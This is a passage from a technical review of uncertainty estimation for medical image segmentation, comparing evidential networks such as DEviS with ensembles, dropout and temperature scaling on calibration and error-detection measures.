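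One remedy is to count only the voxels within 15 mm of the predicted or the true boundary, as Brioso, Mondo and colleagues (2026) do in *Budget-Aware Uncertainty for Radiotherapy Segmentation QA Using nnU-Net*. In the example above, counting only the edge voxels would give a calibration error of 0.20. *Spatially-Aware Evaluation of Segmentation Uncertainty* (2025) groups voxels by their distance from the true boundary instead of by confidence. It compares average uncertainty with average error in each band and gives the bands nearest the boundary the most weight. The average calibration error that Barfoot and colleagues use in training counts every confidence bin equally, however few voxels it holds, and would be 0.10 in the example.

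Pooling patients can hide miscalibration too. If a model is 10 points overconfident on half its patients and 10 points underconfident on the other half, the gaps cancel. Jungo and Reyes found that their models were reasonably calibrated over a whole dataset, but overconfident for about 32% of the brain tumour patients and underconfident for about 28%. Good pooled calibration therefore offers a clinician little reassurance about an individual patient. *Confidence is Not Reliability* (2026) raised the same concern about tumour sub-regions, since an overall figure can hide a failure in one of them.

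### Whether uncertain voxels are the wrong ones

For the second question, the simplest measure treats the uncertainty map as if it were a segmentation of the errors. Let $U_\tau$ be the set of voxels whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold $\tau$, and $E$ the set of voxels the model labelled wrongly. The uncertainty–error overlap is the Dice score between them:

$$\text{UEO}(\tau)=\frac{2\,|U_\tau\cap E|}{|U_\tau|+|E|}$$

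Background pixels that are confident and correct are in neither the uncertain set nor the error set, so adding more of them doesn't change the overlap. The overlap does depend on the threshold for counting a pixel as uncertain. *QCResUNet* (2024) searched for the threshold that gave the best overlap on validation scans, and found values from 0.10 to 0.40 depending on the network, the dataset and the tissue. *CRISP* (2022) argued that thresholding discards much of the information in the uncertainty map, and instead used the mutual information between the raw uncertainty and the error map.

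Two older statistics also avoid a threshold. The point-biserial correlation is the ordinary correlation between uncertainty and a variable that is 1 at wrong voxels and 0 at correct ones. If $q$ is the share of voxels that are wrong, $\bar u_1$ and $\bar u_0$ are the average uncertainties of wrong and correct voxels, and $s_u$ is the standard deviation of uncertainty over all voxels, then

$$r=\frac{\bar u_1-\bar u_0}{s_u}\sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

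The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic compares two cumulative distributions. $F_0(t)$ is the share of correct voxels with uncertainty at or below $t$, and $F_1(t)$ is the same share for wrong voxels:

$$D=\max_t\,\big|F_0(t)-F_1(t)\big|$$

It is 1 if some threshold separates the wrong voxels from the correct ones perfectly, and 0 if the two distributions are identical.

When errors are rare, these measures can give very different results for the same map. Take a slice of 10,000 pixels with 100 errors. Suppose the uncertainty is equally high at all 100 errors and at 198 of the 9,900 correct pixels, and zero everywhere else. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is 0.98, close to its maximum of 1. The point-biserial correlation is only 0.57 and the overlap is 0.50, because two thirds of the highlighted pixels are correct. Whether such a map is good depends on its use. A physician who checks every highlighted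 pixel will find all the errors, but most of the pixels checked will not contain one.

The area under the ROC curve is also a common choice. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong voxel has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one. It has the same weakness as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, so *Improving Uncertainty-Error Correspondence in Deep Bayesian Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) reports precision–recall curves alongside it. Precision is the share of uncertain voxels that are wrong (one third in the example), and recall is the share of wrong voxels that are uncertain (all of them).

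Imbalance also affects a measure described in *Confidence—Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis* (Xu, Arias-Londoño and Godino-Llorente, 2026). The measure is the share of predictions that are either accurate and certain or inaccurate and uncertain. A network that is certain about every pixel of the example slice would score 0.99 and flag none of its errors.

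A model can be well calibrated yet poor at ranking wrong voxels as less certain than correct ones, and the reverse also happens. One network that Jungo and Reyes tested learned to output a variance for its logits as well as the logits. Its calibration error on brain tumours was 1.1%, close to the plain softmax network's 0.9%, but the overlap between its uncertain voxels and its errors was only 0.05, against 0.43 for the plain network. By contrast, the brain tumour model in *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* (2026) was overconfident in all three tumour regions, with calibration errors of 0.07 to 0.08, yet its confidence ranked wrong voxels below correct ones with an area under the ROC curve of 0.86 to 0.88. Combining three networks lowered the calibration error by about 0.01 and improved the ranking by less than that. An overconfident model can therefore still give a usable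 uncertainty map, as long as readers don't treat its values as probabilities.

### Whether uncertain cases are the bad ones

To rank whole slices or patients, a study first has to reduce the uncertainty map to one number, often the average over all voxels. *Lost in the Folds* (2026) treats failure detection as a test at this level, because a clinic needs to flag whole patients whose segmentation has failed. A common measure is Spearman's rank correlation between that number and the Dice score. With $n$ cases and no ties, it is

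$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between case $i$'s rank by uncertainty and its rank by Dice. The ideal value is −1, with the most uncertain case having the lowest Dice score.

Average uncertainty over all voxels is a poor guide to Dice when the target varies in size. For example, if a model misses 300 of an organ's 10,000 pixels in one slice, its Dice score is 0.98. If it misses 150 of 200 pixels in another slice, near the organ's tip, its score is 0.40. The first slice contains twice as many errors, so an uncertainty map that matched the errors exactly would have a higher average on the slice with the higher Dice score. *CRISP* reduces this problem by dividing the total uncertainty by the number of foreground pixels.

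The area under the risk–coverage curve asks what happens if the model keeps only its most certain cases. Sort the cases from most to least certain, and let $\ell_i$ be the error of the $i$-th case, for example 1 for a misclassified image and 0 for a correct one. The risk at each step is the average error of the cases kept so far, and the area averages the risk over all steps:

$$\text{AURC}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ell_i$$

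With four images and one error, the area under the risk-coverage curve is 0.06 if the error is the least certain case and 0.52 if it is the most certain. Lower is better, but the area also depends on accuracy, so with two errors among the four images it is 0.21 even if they are the two least certain cases.

Jungo and Reyes concluded in 2019 that adding up voxel uncertainties was not reliable enough for detecting failed segmentations. They tested dropout, ensembles and similar methods, but not evidential networks.

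### An evidential U-Net on heart and prostate scans

Tan and colleagues tested an evidential network on both voxels and slices. They used two public MRI datasets, one for segmenting the left atrium of the heart and one for the prostate, and held out 20% of each for testing. Their network was a 2D U-Net, a standard design that compresses the image to extract features and then expands it back to full size. It had about two million weights and produced two evidence values per pixel.

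They compared the evidential network with three softmax alternatives of the same design. One was a single network, with the entropy of its scores, $-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$, as the uncertainty. The others were Monte Carlo dropout and an ensemble of five networks, both with the standard deviation of the outputs as the uncertainty. They calculated each measure on every 2D slice and averaged over the slices. Ranges in the table for the evidential network cover vacuity, epistemic variance and aleatoric variance.

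| | Evidential | Softmax entropy | Monte Carlo dropout | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prostate** | | | | |
| Dice | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Brier score | 0.0038 | 0.0040 | 0.0034 | 0.0029 |
| Negative log-likelihood | 0.031 | 0.055 | 0.035 | 0.023 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Point-biserial | 0.48 to 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Spearman with slice Dice | −0.38 to −0.45 | −0.44 | −0.53 | −0.62 |
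| **Heart** | | | | |
| Dice | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Brier score | 0.00018 | 0.00024 | 0.00019 | 0.00016 |
| Negative log-likelihood | 0.0051 | 0.0034 | 0.0018 | 0.0012 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Point-biserial | 0.51 to 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.48 |

The evidential network ranked pixels within a slice best on both organs. Its lead over the ensemble was large on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic and modest on the point-biserial correlation (0.51 against 0.45 on the prostate). The 10,000-pixel example also combined a statistic near 1 with a correlation near 0.5, so the evidential network probably assigned high uncertainty to nearly all the errors and to a larger number of correct pixels. Tan and colleagues' example images fit this, with raised uncertainty around isolated false patches and where the predicted boundary differed from the true one.

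The ensemble's uncertainty was better than the evidential network's for picking out the worst prostate slices. It correlated with the slice's Dice score at −0.62, while the best of the three evidential uncertainties reached only −0.45, about the same as plain entropy. On the heart, both methods were close to −0.8. The evidential averages correlated more strongly than the ensemble's with the slice's Brier score (0.90 against 0.77 on the prostate). The two scores can rank slices differently because the Brier score rises with the number of wrong pixels, while the Dice score depends on how large the organ is.

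Calibration was mixed. The ensemble had the best Brier score and log-likelihood on both organs. On the heart, the evidential network's Brier score was nearly as good, but its log-likelihood was the worst of the four, about four times the ensemble's. The 1 that the method adds to each class's evidence may explain this. With evidence of 200 for background and none for the atrium, the expected probability of background is 201/202, or 0.995. The penalty is 0.005 in log-likelihood, about the network's whole score on the heart, but only 0.00002 in Brier score. A softmax network can give the same easy pixel a probability of almost exactly 1 and incur almost no penalty. If this is the cause, the evidential network was slightly underconfident on many easy pixels, which matters little to a clinician.

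There are some reasons to be cautious about the evidential network's lead. Tan and colleagues trained the plain softmax network on a Dice loss alone, and ran dropout on the same model. Lux and colleagues showed that Dice training causes overconfidence, so part of the lead may come from the change of loss rather than the Dirichlet output. The standard deviation of an ensemble also misses doubt that its networks share. If all five networks give an edge pixel a score of 0.5, the standard deviation is zero, although the average score is as uncertain as possible. The entropy of the average score would capture that doubt, but Tan and colleagues did not report results for it. The evidential network was also scored on three uncertainty measures, and the best one differed by organ (aleatoric variance on the heart, vacuity and epistemic variance on the prostate). Tan and colleagues reported one figure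 per model, without the spread over repeated training runs, so a difference of 0.06 is hard to interpret.

They also tested the uncertainties in active learning, where a model trained on a few labelled images chooses which images an expert should label next. If the model is most uncertain about what it has yet to learn, labelling the most uncertain slices should help it learn faster. In each round, the model received the slices with the highest total uncertainty, 6 for the prostate and 20 for the heart, and trained for another 10 or 20 passes through the data. After 50 rounds, every model had reached roughly the Dice score it would have had with all the labels, using 68% of the training data for the heart and 75% for the prostate. Choosing slices by evidential uncertainty reached that score no sooner than choosing by softmax entropy, and random choice ended within 0.01 of it.

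The evidential models' uncertainty still tracked pixel errors better, with point-biserial correlations of 0.39 to 0.52 at the end, against 0.22 to 0.27 for the conventional models. So uncertainty that marked errors fairly well was not useful for choosing training data. This may again be partly due to size, because a total over all pixels favours slices with a large organ and a long boundary, whether or not they contain anything new.

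### Temperature scaling

Tan and colleagues compared the networks as they came out of training. Overconfidence, however, has a cheap repair that needs no retraining, which Guo and colleagues proposed in 2017. Temperature scaling divides every logit by a single positive number $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Dividing logits of 4 and 1 by a temperature $T$ before the softmax gives a top score of 0.95 at $T=1$, 0.82 at $T=2$ and 0.73 at $T=3$. Developers usually choose the $T$ that minimises the negative log-likelihood on labelled images not used in training. Dividing by a positive $T$ never changes which logit is largest, so the predicted outline and its Dice score stay the same.

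Brioso and colleagues applied temperature scaling to a network that outlines lymph nodes and the spleen for radiotherapy of the bone marrow and lymph nodes. They tested on 20 of their 45 patients, five in each of four splits. With $T$ fixed at 3, the calibration error near the boundary fell from 0.062 to 0.031. An ensemble of five networks without scaling reached only 0.058.

Brioso and colleagues found that temperature scaling raised the share of missed tissue that fell within the most uncertain 2% of each scan from 72% to 97%. With two classes, scaling should not change the ranking of voxels, because a voxel with a smaller gap between its logits is less certain at any temperature. The likely reason for the change is rounding. An overconfident network gives many voxels a score of exactly 0 or 1, so their entropies tie at zero, and Brioso and colleagues filled the rest of the 2% with random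 picks from the tied voxels. Scaling moves the scores away from 0 and 1, which separates the missed tissue from the true background. The same problem may have held back the softmax networks in Tan and colleagues' comparison, since Dice training pushes scores to the extremes.

Temperature scaling applies one correction to every voxel, and a temperature chosen on one hospital's scans may not suit another's. According to *CARD* (2026), more flexible methods that vary the correction across the image can also fail when the scanner, the imaging protocol or the appearance of the images changes.

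### A controlled comparison on ultrasound

An evidential loss and temperature scaling both act on overconfidence, so the evidential network may lose its advantage once the ordinary network has been scaled. Song, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Controlled Audit of Architectural Complexity in Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Organ Ultrasound Classification*. Their networks assign one of ten classes to a whole image, and each class combines an organ with a finding, such as a benign or malignant breast lesion.

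The study's main dataset had 4,403 images from five organ groups, and a second, used to check whether the findings recurred, had 16,520 images from three. The study started from an elaborate evidential system, with several specialised sub-networks and a gate that weighted them by uncertainty, and tested which of its parts were worth keeping. The most useful comparison for evidential learning is between two simpler networks of identical design, one trained with cross-entropy and the other with the digamma loss and a penalty on evidence for every class, including the correct one. The weight of this penalty rose to 1 over the first ten passes through the training data.

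Song and colleagues trained every model ten times, using different random seeds but the same split of images. They used 65% of the images for training, 10% for deciding when to stop training, 5% for fitting the temperature and 20% for testing. They fitted a separate temperature for each trained network, whichever loss it used. The table gives averages over the ten runs.

| | Evidential loss | Cross-entropy |
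|---|---|---|
| **Main dataset (4,403 images)** | | |
| Calibration error, before scaling | 0.057 | 0.078 |
| Calibration error, after scaling | 0.044 | 0.031 |
| Negative log-likelihood, before scaling | 0.457 | 0.455 |
| Negative log-likelihood, after scaling | 0.443 | 0.376 |
| Area under risk–coverage curve | 0.088 | 0.051 |
| **Second dataset (16,520 images)** | | |
| Calibration error, before scaling | 0.048 | 0.017 |
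| Calibration error, after scaling | 0.013 | 0.009 |
| Negative log-likelihood, before scaling | 0.137 | 0.121 |
| Negative log-likelihood, after scaling | 0.109 | 0.087 |
| Area under risk–coverage curve | 0.010 | 0.003 |

On the main dataset, the evidential network was better calibrated before scaling, but cross-entropy was better calibrated after it. On the second dataset, cross-entropy was already better calibrated before scaling. Cross-entropy also had the better risk–coverage area on both datasets. Because the two networks classified about equally well, this difference comes mostly from how well their confidence ranks the errors.

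On the main dataset, scaling only one network distorts the comparison. A scaled evidential network gets 0.044 and an unscaled ordinary one gets 0.078, which makes evidential learning look clearly better. When only the ordinary network is scaled, it gets 0.031 and the evidential network gets 0.057, so the ordinary network's advantage is twice as large as when both are scaled. Either way, the comparison mixes the effect of the training loss with the effect of one number fitted on 219 images. The evidential loss already contains a penalty that restrains confidence during training, and scaling gives the ordinary network a similar restraint afterwards. Comparing both networks unscaled is also fair, but it answers the narrower question of which has better probabilities without correction.

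This result does not settle whether evidential uncertainty is useful, because Song and colleagues used the highest softmax score as the confidence for every network, including the evidential ones. Evidential networks learn to make the expected probability under their Dirichlet distribution accurate, which can differ greatly from the softmax score. With ten classes and the softplus function that Song and colleagues used, a logit of 20 for one class and −5 for the others gives a softmax score of almost exactly 1, but an expected probability of 0.70. Their audit therefore tests whether the evidential loss is a good way to train an ordinary classifier. Vacuity or the expected probability might have ordered the errors better, but they did not report either as a score.

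Evidential training did better than cross-entropy on one of two tests with unfamiliar images. Song and colleagues showed the networks from the main dataset ultrasound images of fetuses and measured how well low confidence separated these from images of the familiar organs. The area under the ROC curve was 0.96 for the evidential network and 0.94 for cross-entropy. On the second dataset, with lung images as the unfamiliar ones, both scored 0.93. The team had decided in advance to reject any replacement for the elaborate evidential system if the data could not rule out a loss of 0.03 or more on this measure. The simple cross-entropy network failed that requirement on the fetal images, so they recommended it, with temperature scaling, for familiar images only.

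Temperature scaling also failed to transfer to the second dataset. Song and colleagues ran the elaborate system, trained on the main dataset, on 648 breast images from the second, keeping the original temperatures. The calibration error was 0.183 without scaling and 0.194 with it. The system almost always recognised the images as breast, but it told benign from malignant lesions correctly only about 60% of the time.

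These figures may not generalise to new patients or to segmentation. The public image collections did not identify patients, so images of the same person may have appeared in both the training and test sets. The ten runs measure how much the results vary with training, not between patients. Segmentation networks have few classes and many easy voxels, so a similar audit on segmentation could give different results. But the ultrasound study repeated training and applied the same correction to both sides of the comparison, a standard that the 2024 heart and prostate study did not meet.

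### Calibrating a segmentation network without a Dirichlet output

Temperature scaling is applied after training, while other methods change how an ordinary segmentation network is trained so that its softmax scores are better calibrated. In *Rethinking Model Calibration through Spectral Entropy Regularization in Medical Image Segmentation*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) start from the observation that overconfident networks produce confidence maps that are too smooth, with uniformly high confidence right up to the edge of the organ, where it should drop.

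They measure smoothness with a Fourier transform, which expresses the map as a sum of waves. Broad, gradual changes appear as low frequencies, and fine detail at the boundary as high ones. For each training scan, the method takes the largest logit at every voxel, transforms the resulting map, and adds up the power in $K$ frequency bands. If $P_k$ is the share of the power in band $k$, the spectral entropy is

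$$H=-\sum_{k=1}^{K}P_k\log P_k$$

With five bands and 90% of the power in the lowest, the entropy might be about 0.44, and with equal power in each it is 1.61. The method then sets a target entropy from the average power over recent batches of scans (50 in the main experiments), and adds a penalty to the cross-entropy loss when a scan falls short of it:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}+\lambda\,\big[\max(0,\,H_{\text{target}}-H)\big]^2$$

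A scan whose entropy is above the target pays nothing. The weight $\lambda$ is small, around 0.01.

Cheng and colleagues tested this on six public datasets, covering brain tumours, infant brains, abdominal organs, the heart, liver tumours and the prostate. With a U-Net, the expected calibration error was lower than with plain cross-entropy on all six, falling for example from 0.0091 to 0.0015 on brain tumours and from 0.0255 to 0.0008 on abdominal organs. The Dice score rose by 0.2 to 3.1 percentage points. The gain in calibration was small on the prostate, where the error fell only from 0.0117 to 0.0108, and a variant of the measure that uses equally filled bins and excludes near-zero probabilities got worse, from 0.048 to 0.056. Much of the benefit came from averaging over recent batches, since without it the error on abdominal organs was still 0.0170.

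It is less clear why the method works. Multiplying every logit by ten would make the softmax scores far more confident without changing the share of power in each frequency band, so the penalty would stay the same. The penalty therefore cannot control overconfidence directly. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the entropy ignores scale, but argue that a network which has to move power into the higher frequencies also raises the total power, because otherwise its segmentation would suffer. The penalty also does not depend on whether the network was right about a voxel, so the calibration has to come from the penalty's interaction with the cross-entropy term.

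The comparison is also incomplete, because the rival methods were all changes to the training loss, such as label smoothing, which trains the network towards slightly softened labels. Cheng and colleagues did not include temperature scaling, an ensemble or an evidential network. They do not describe restricting the calibration error to the area near the boundary, so the very low figures are probably due in part to background that is easy to classify. They also did not measure whether wrong voxels rank below correct ones by the improved confidence, the test on which the evidential network had its clearest advantage for the heart and prostate scans.

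## Uncertainty maps for segmentation

DEviS, the evidential method of Zou and colleagues, colours each voxel of a scan by its vacuity, so a reader can look for errors where the colour is strongest. It builds on TBraTS, an earlier brain tumour network. The group compared both with ensembles and other sampling methods, mostly on images they had deliberately degraded. Other researchers have since retrained DEviS on different data, with less favourable results.

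### From TBraTS to DEviS

*TBraTS* (Zou, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) replaced the softmax output of two 3D networks, V-Net and Attention U-Net, with softplus evidence and a Dirichlet distribution. *Progressive Uncertainty-Guided Evidential U-KAN for Trustworthy Medical Image Segmentation* (Yang, Ma and Chen, 2025) credits Zou and colleagues with bringing evidential learning to medical segmentation, but Huang, Denœux and others had segmented tumours with belief functions in 2021.

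TBraTS combined the digamma loss with the penalty on misleading evidence, at a weight of 0.2, and added a Dice loss at a weight of 1. In its usual form, the Dice loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Dice}} = 1-\frac{2\sum_i y_i p_i+\varepsilon}{\sum_i y_i+\sum_i p_i+\varepsilon}$$

where $p_i$ is the tumour probability at voxel $i$, $y_i$ is 1 if the voxel is tumour and 0 if not, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The extra loss is there because tumours are small. If 1% of voxels are tumour, a network that gives every voxel a tumour probability of 0.01 has an average cross-entropy of only 0.056, but a Dice loss of 0.99. The price is the overconfidence that Lux and colleagues traced to Dice training, and a weight of 1 is far above those that Tan and colleagues later used.

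Zou and colleagues used MRI scans of 335 brain tumour patients, held out 35 patients for testing, and added increasing amounts of random noise to the test scans. V-Net and Attention U-Net did well on clean scans but deteriorated quickly as the noise grew, and adding the Dirichlet output slowed this decline. With the Dirichlet output, calibration error and the overlap between uncertainty and error also worsened, but more slowly than with dropout or an ensemble.

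In 2023 the group posted a successor called EvidenceCap, which became DEviS. It cut the weight of the penalty on misleading evidence tenfold and added a penalty that ties vacuity to correctness, as well as a rule for rejecting whole images.

### Rewarding the right kind of doubt

The further penalty is meant to leave as many voxels as possible either "accurate and certain" or "inaccurate and uncertain". A network cannot learn directly from counts of such voxels, because they change in jumps, so DEviS uses a smooth substitute. Summed over the $K$ classes, it comes to

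$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CUP}} = -\beta_t\sum_{\text{correct}}(1-u)\log(1-u)\;-\;(1-\beta_t)\sum_{\text{wrong}}(K-1+u)\log u$$

where $u$ is the vacuity of a voxel. Take two of the voxels from the three-class example. Voxel A, with a vacuity of 0.067, adds 5.6 if its label is wrong and 0.06 if it is right, before weighting. Voxel C, with a vacuity of 0.79, adds 0.66 if wrong and 0.33 if right. A confident mistake is therefore by far the most expensive outcome.

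The weight $\beta_t$ equals $0.01^{\,1-t/T}$, where $t$ is the current pass through the training data and $T$ is the total number of passes. It is 0.01 at the start, 0.1 halfway through and 1 at the end, so wrong voxels carry more weight than correct ones for about 85% of training.

In the term for correct voxels as written, the quantity $-(1-u)\log(1-u)$ is zero at a vacuity of 0, peaks at 0.63, and falls back to zero at 1. A correctly labelled voxel with a vacuity of 0.9 can therefore reduce this penalty by becoming more uncertain. The other losses counteract this by rewarding evidence for the correct class, so the flaw may do little harm in practice.

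Comparing TBraTS and DEviS on the same U-Net and the same brain scans gives the best indication of what the new penalty contributes. Calibration error was 0.0062 with TBraTS and 0.0058 with DEviS on clean scans, and 0.0097 and 0.0088 on noisy scans. The Dice score on noisy scans was 0.698 with TBraTS and 0.718 with DEviS. These differences all favour DEviS but are small, and the lower weight on misleading evidence may account for part of them.

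### Clean and degraded images

Zou and colleagues tested DEviS on 2,594 photographs of skin lesions, 131 CT scans of the liver and the 335 brain tumour patients. They degraded the test images by adding random noise and blanking out small square patches, and also blurred the liver and brain scans. The table covers clean images and one level of noise for each dataset. Besides an ensemble and dropout, it includes test-time augmentation, which runs one network on several altered copies of an image, and the Probabilistic U-Net, which learns to produce many plausible outlines for the same image. nnU-Net is a version of the U-Net that configures itself for each dataset.

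| | Ensemble | Dropout | Test-time augmentation | Probabilistic U-Net | DEviS on U-Net | DEviS on nnU-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Skin** | | | | | | |
| Dice, clean | 0.839 | 0.849 | 0.870 | 0.857 | 0.868 | 0.873 |
| Dice, noisy | 0.425 | 0.369 | 0.473 | 0.580 | 0.607 | 0.789 |
| Calibration error, clean | 0.049 | 0.052 | 0.048 | 0.055 | 0.048 | 0.047 |
| Calibration error, noisy | 0.142 | 0.163 | 0.159 | 0.130 | 0.119 | 0.090 |
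| **Liver** | | | | | | |
| Dice, clean | 0.856 | 0.874 | 0.827 | 0.938 | 0.933 | 0.946 |
| Dice, noisy | 0.603 | 0.607 | 0.536 | 0.690 | 0.800 | 0.773 |
| Calibration error, clean | 0.031 | 0.034 | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.020 | 0.016 |
| Calibration error, noisy | 0.077 | 0.093 | 0.101 | 0.086 | 0.047 | 0.044 |
| **Brain** | | | | | | |
| Dice, clean | 0.857 | 0.825 | 0.841 | 0.864 | 0.850 | 0.855 |
| Dice, noisy | 0.709 | 0.662 | 0.682 | 0.470 | 0.718 | 0.636 |
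| Calibration error, clean | 0.0091 | 0.0062 | 0.0064 | 0.0058 | 0.0058 | 0.0058 |
| Calibration error, noisy | 0.0211 | 0.0104 | 0.0112 | 0.0143 | 0.0088 | 0.0185 |

The fair comparison uses the U-Net version of DEviS, because the rival methods also used U-Nets. On clean images, it gained little over them. On skin, it had the same calibration error as test-time augmentation (0.048) and an almost identical Dice score. On the liver, the Probabilistic U-Net was slightly better on both measures, and on the brain it had the same calibration error as DEviS and a higher Dice score. Matching the better sampling methods in one pass is still useful, but only because it saves computation.

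Under noise, DEviS on a U-Net had the highest Dice score and the lowest calibration error of the U-Net methods on all three datasets. Its Dice lead was wide on the liver (0.800 against 0.690 for the next best) and narrow on the brain (0.718 against 0.709). Noise still more than doubled its calibration error on the skin and liver images, because the network made more errors and its confidence did not fall enough to match.

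The pattern did not hold for nnU-Net on brain scans. With DEviS, its Dice score under noise was 0.636, lower than for the ensemble, dropout or test-time augmentation, and its calibration error was three times its value on clean scans. Zou and colleagues explain that nnU-Net and V-Net already resist noise to some degree, so DEviS adds only a little. That could account for a small gain, but hardly for a score below that of an ensemble of plain U-Nets. Attention U-Net with DEviS reached 0.803 on the same noisy scans. The benefit evidently depends on which network the evidential layer is added to, so a hospital could not assume it would get the same benefit with its own network.

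Much of the improvement under noise was in the segmentation itself. Zou and colleagues report that DEviS raised the Dice score of a U-Net by 10.6% on average across the noise levels on skin, and the score of an nnU-Net by 23.7% on the liver. A training objective that makes a network more robust is useful, but these gains do not show that high vacuity marks the voxels that remain wrong. Gains under artificial noise also may not carry over to the changes that hospitals meet, such as a new scanner or an implant.

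### Times and overlap scores

On the skin images, DEviS on a U-Net took 0.07 seconds and the ensemble took 13.88, about 200 times as long. On the brain scans, they took 1.79 and 1,627 seconds, a ratio of about 900. The ensemble needed only 10 times as many arithmetic operations as DEviS on skin and 5.5 times as many on the brain, so most of the gap must come from how the software ran the ensemble. In the earlier TBraTS experiments, on the same model of graphics card, the ensemble took about 195 seconds per brain scan, an eighth of the 1,627 seconds. A speedup of five to ten times is a safer estimate. Against the Probabilistic U-Net, which took 0.14 seconds on skin, DEviS was only about twice as fast.

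The uncertainty–error overlap would be the most direct test of whether the map marks errors, but it is harder to interpret. DEviS scored between 0.87 and 0.95 on clean images, depending on the network and dataset. An overlap of 0.9 would mean that the map highlighted nearly every wrong voxel and almost nothing else. Jungo and Reyes measured 0.43 for a plain network on brain tumours. In the DEviS results, the overlap score on clean images equals the outline's Dice score or exceeds it by at most 0.04, for every method on every dataset. There is no obvious reason for the overlap with errors to follow the outline's accuracy so closely. The calculation may have measured coverage of the lesion rather than coverage of the errors.

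Li, Sui and colleagues (2025), who were outside the group, ran a better test in *Uncertainty-Supervised Interpretable and Robust Evidential Segmentation*. They retrained DEviS on heart MRI and retinal photographs to compare it with their own method.

| | DEviS | Ensemble | Dropout | Test-time augmentation | Probabilistic U-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Heart** | | | | | |
| Uncertainty–error overlap | 0.269 | 0.246 | 0.149 | 0.277 | 0.177 |
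| Calibration error | 0.007 | 0.008 | 0.276 | 0.025 | 0.011 |
| **Retina** | | | | | |
| Uncertainty–error overlap | 0.359 | 0.160 | 0.117 | 0.305 | 0.384 |
| Calibration error | 0.065 | 0.037 | 0.277 | 0.051 | 0.035 |

The overlaps are about a third of those that Zou and colleagues reported. DEviS still beat the ensemble on both datasets, clearly on the retina and barely on the heart. This agrees with Tan and colleagues' finding that evidential uncertainty ranks pixels well within an image. DEviS's calibration was the best of the five on the heart and the second worst on the retina. These results give some support for using vacuity to locate errors, but the overlaps are so low that most of the highlighted area is correctly segmented or most of the errors are not highlighted.

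### Rejecting whole images

DEviS also includes a filter that decides whether an image is reliable enough to use. For each image $x_m$ in a validation set, it compares accuracy with a confidence derived from the average uncertainty $\tilde u(x_m)$:

$$\text{UCE}(x_m)=\big|\text{acc}(x_m)-e^{-\tilde u(x_m)}\big|$$

The filter uses the average uncertainty of the image with the largest gap as its threshold and rejects any new image whose average is at least that high.

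One unusual validation image can change which images the filter accepts for all later patients. For example, if four validation images have average uncertainties of 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.40, confidences of 0.95, 0.90, 0.82 and 0.67, and accuracies of 0.96, 0.93, 0.70 and 0.62, the gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.01, 0.03, 0.12 and 0.05. The third image has the largest gap, so the filter rejects any image with an average uncertainty of 0.20 or more, which seems sensible. But if the network's accuracy on the first image were only 0.70 at the same uncertainty, that image's gap would be 0.25, the threshold would drop to 0.05, and the filter would reject all four images. If the largest gap instead came from an image that the network segmented almost perfectly at an uncertainty of 0.60, the threshold would rise to 0.60 and the filter would accept all four of the original images.

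Zou and colleagues define $\tilde u$ as the average uncertainty "corresponding to the ground truth" of the segmentation, which most naturally means the average inside the true outline. Their formula for new images uses the same average, but only validation images come with true outlines, so a hospital would have to substitute a different average for new patients. The average inside the predicted outline ignores any tissue the network left out, and if the network misses a tumour entirely, there is nothing to average. The average over the whole image mostly reflects background. Either might work if the threshold is calculated the same way, but the published results do not show how well.

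In one test of the filter, Zou and colleagues used photographs of the retina from a public collection that grades image quality. After training on 300 good images, they applied the filter to 159 good and 141 poor ones. It kept 153 of the good images and 61 (43%) of the poor ones, which raised the share of good images from 53% to 71%. Of the 86 images it rejected, 80 were poor. The grades describe lighting, blur and contrast, so some of the 61 poor images that passed may have been easy enough to segment. A count of the badly segmented images that passed would have been more useful to a clinic.

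The other test used optical coherence tomography, which images the layers of the retina in cross-section. The network trained on images of healthy eyes from Johns Hopkins, and the unfamiliar images came from 10 patients at Duke with diabetic macular oedema, a swelling of the central retina. The distribution of uncertainty differed clearly between the two groups, but because both the hospital and the disease changed, it is unclear which caused the difference. Zou and colleagues present both tests as clinical applications, but they ran them on public datasets. They also acknowledge that DEviS still has flaws on highly unfamiliar images.

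### Matching what a reader can see

These comparisons assume that a good map matches the network's errors. Some researchers would rather have it match the visible features that make a scan hard to read, or the places where experts disagree. All three often occur together at a blurred tumour edge, but they don't always. For example, a network might follow the sharp edge of a metal implant instead of the organ beside it. The edge is clear and no expert would draw the outline there, so a map based on contrast or expert disagreement could show low uncertainty where the network is wrong.

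Li and colleagues took the side of visible features. They proposed that uncertainty should be lower where a boundary is sharp, that noise near a boundary should raise it, and that it should stay negligible far from any boundary. To teach the first of these, they add a penalty over pairs of boundary pixels:

$$\mathcal{L}_{gu}=\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i\neq j\in B}\max\big(0,(u_i-u_j)(g_i-g_j)\big)$$

Here $B$ is the set of boundary pixels, $u$ is vacuity and $g$ is the image gradient, which measures how abruptly brightness changes. If one pixel has a gradient of 0.8 and a vacuity of 0.3, and another has a gradient of 0.2 and a vacuity of 0.1, the pixel with the higher gradient is also the more uncertain one, and the pair adds 0.12 to the penalty. Swapping the two vacuities reduces the pair's penalty to zero. Training needs no uncertainty labels because the image gradient determines the ordering.

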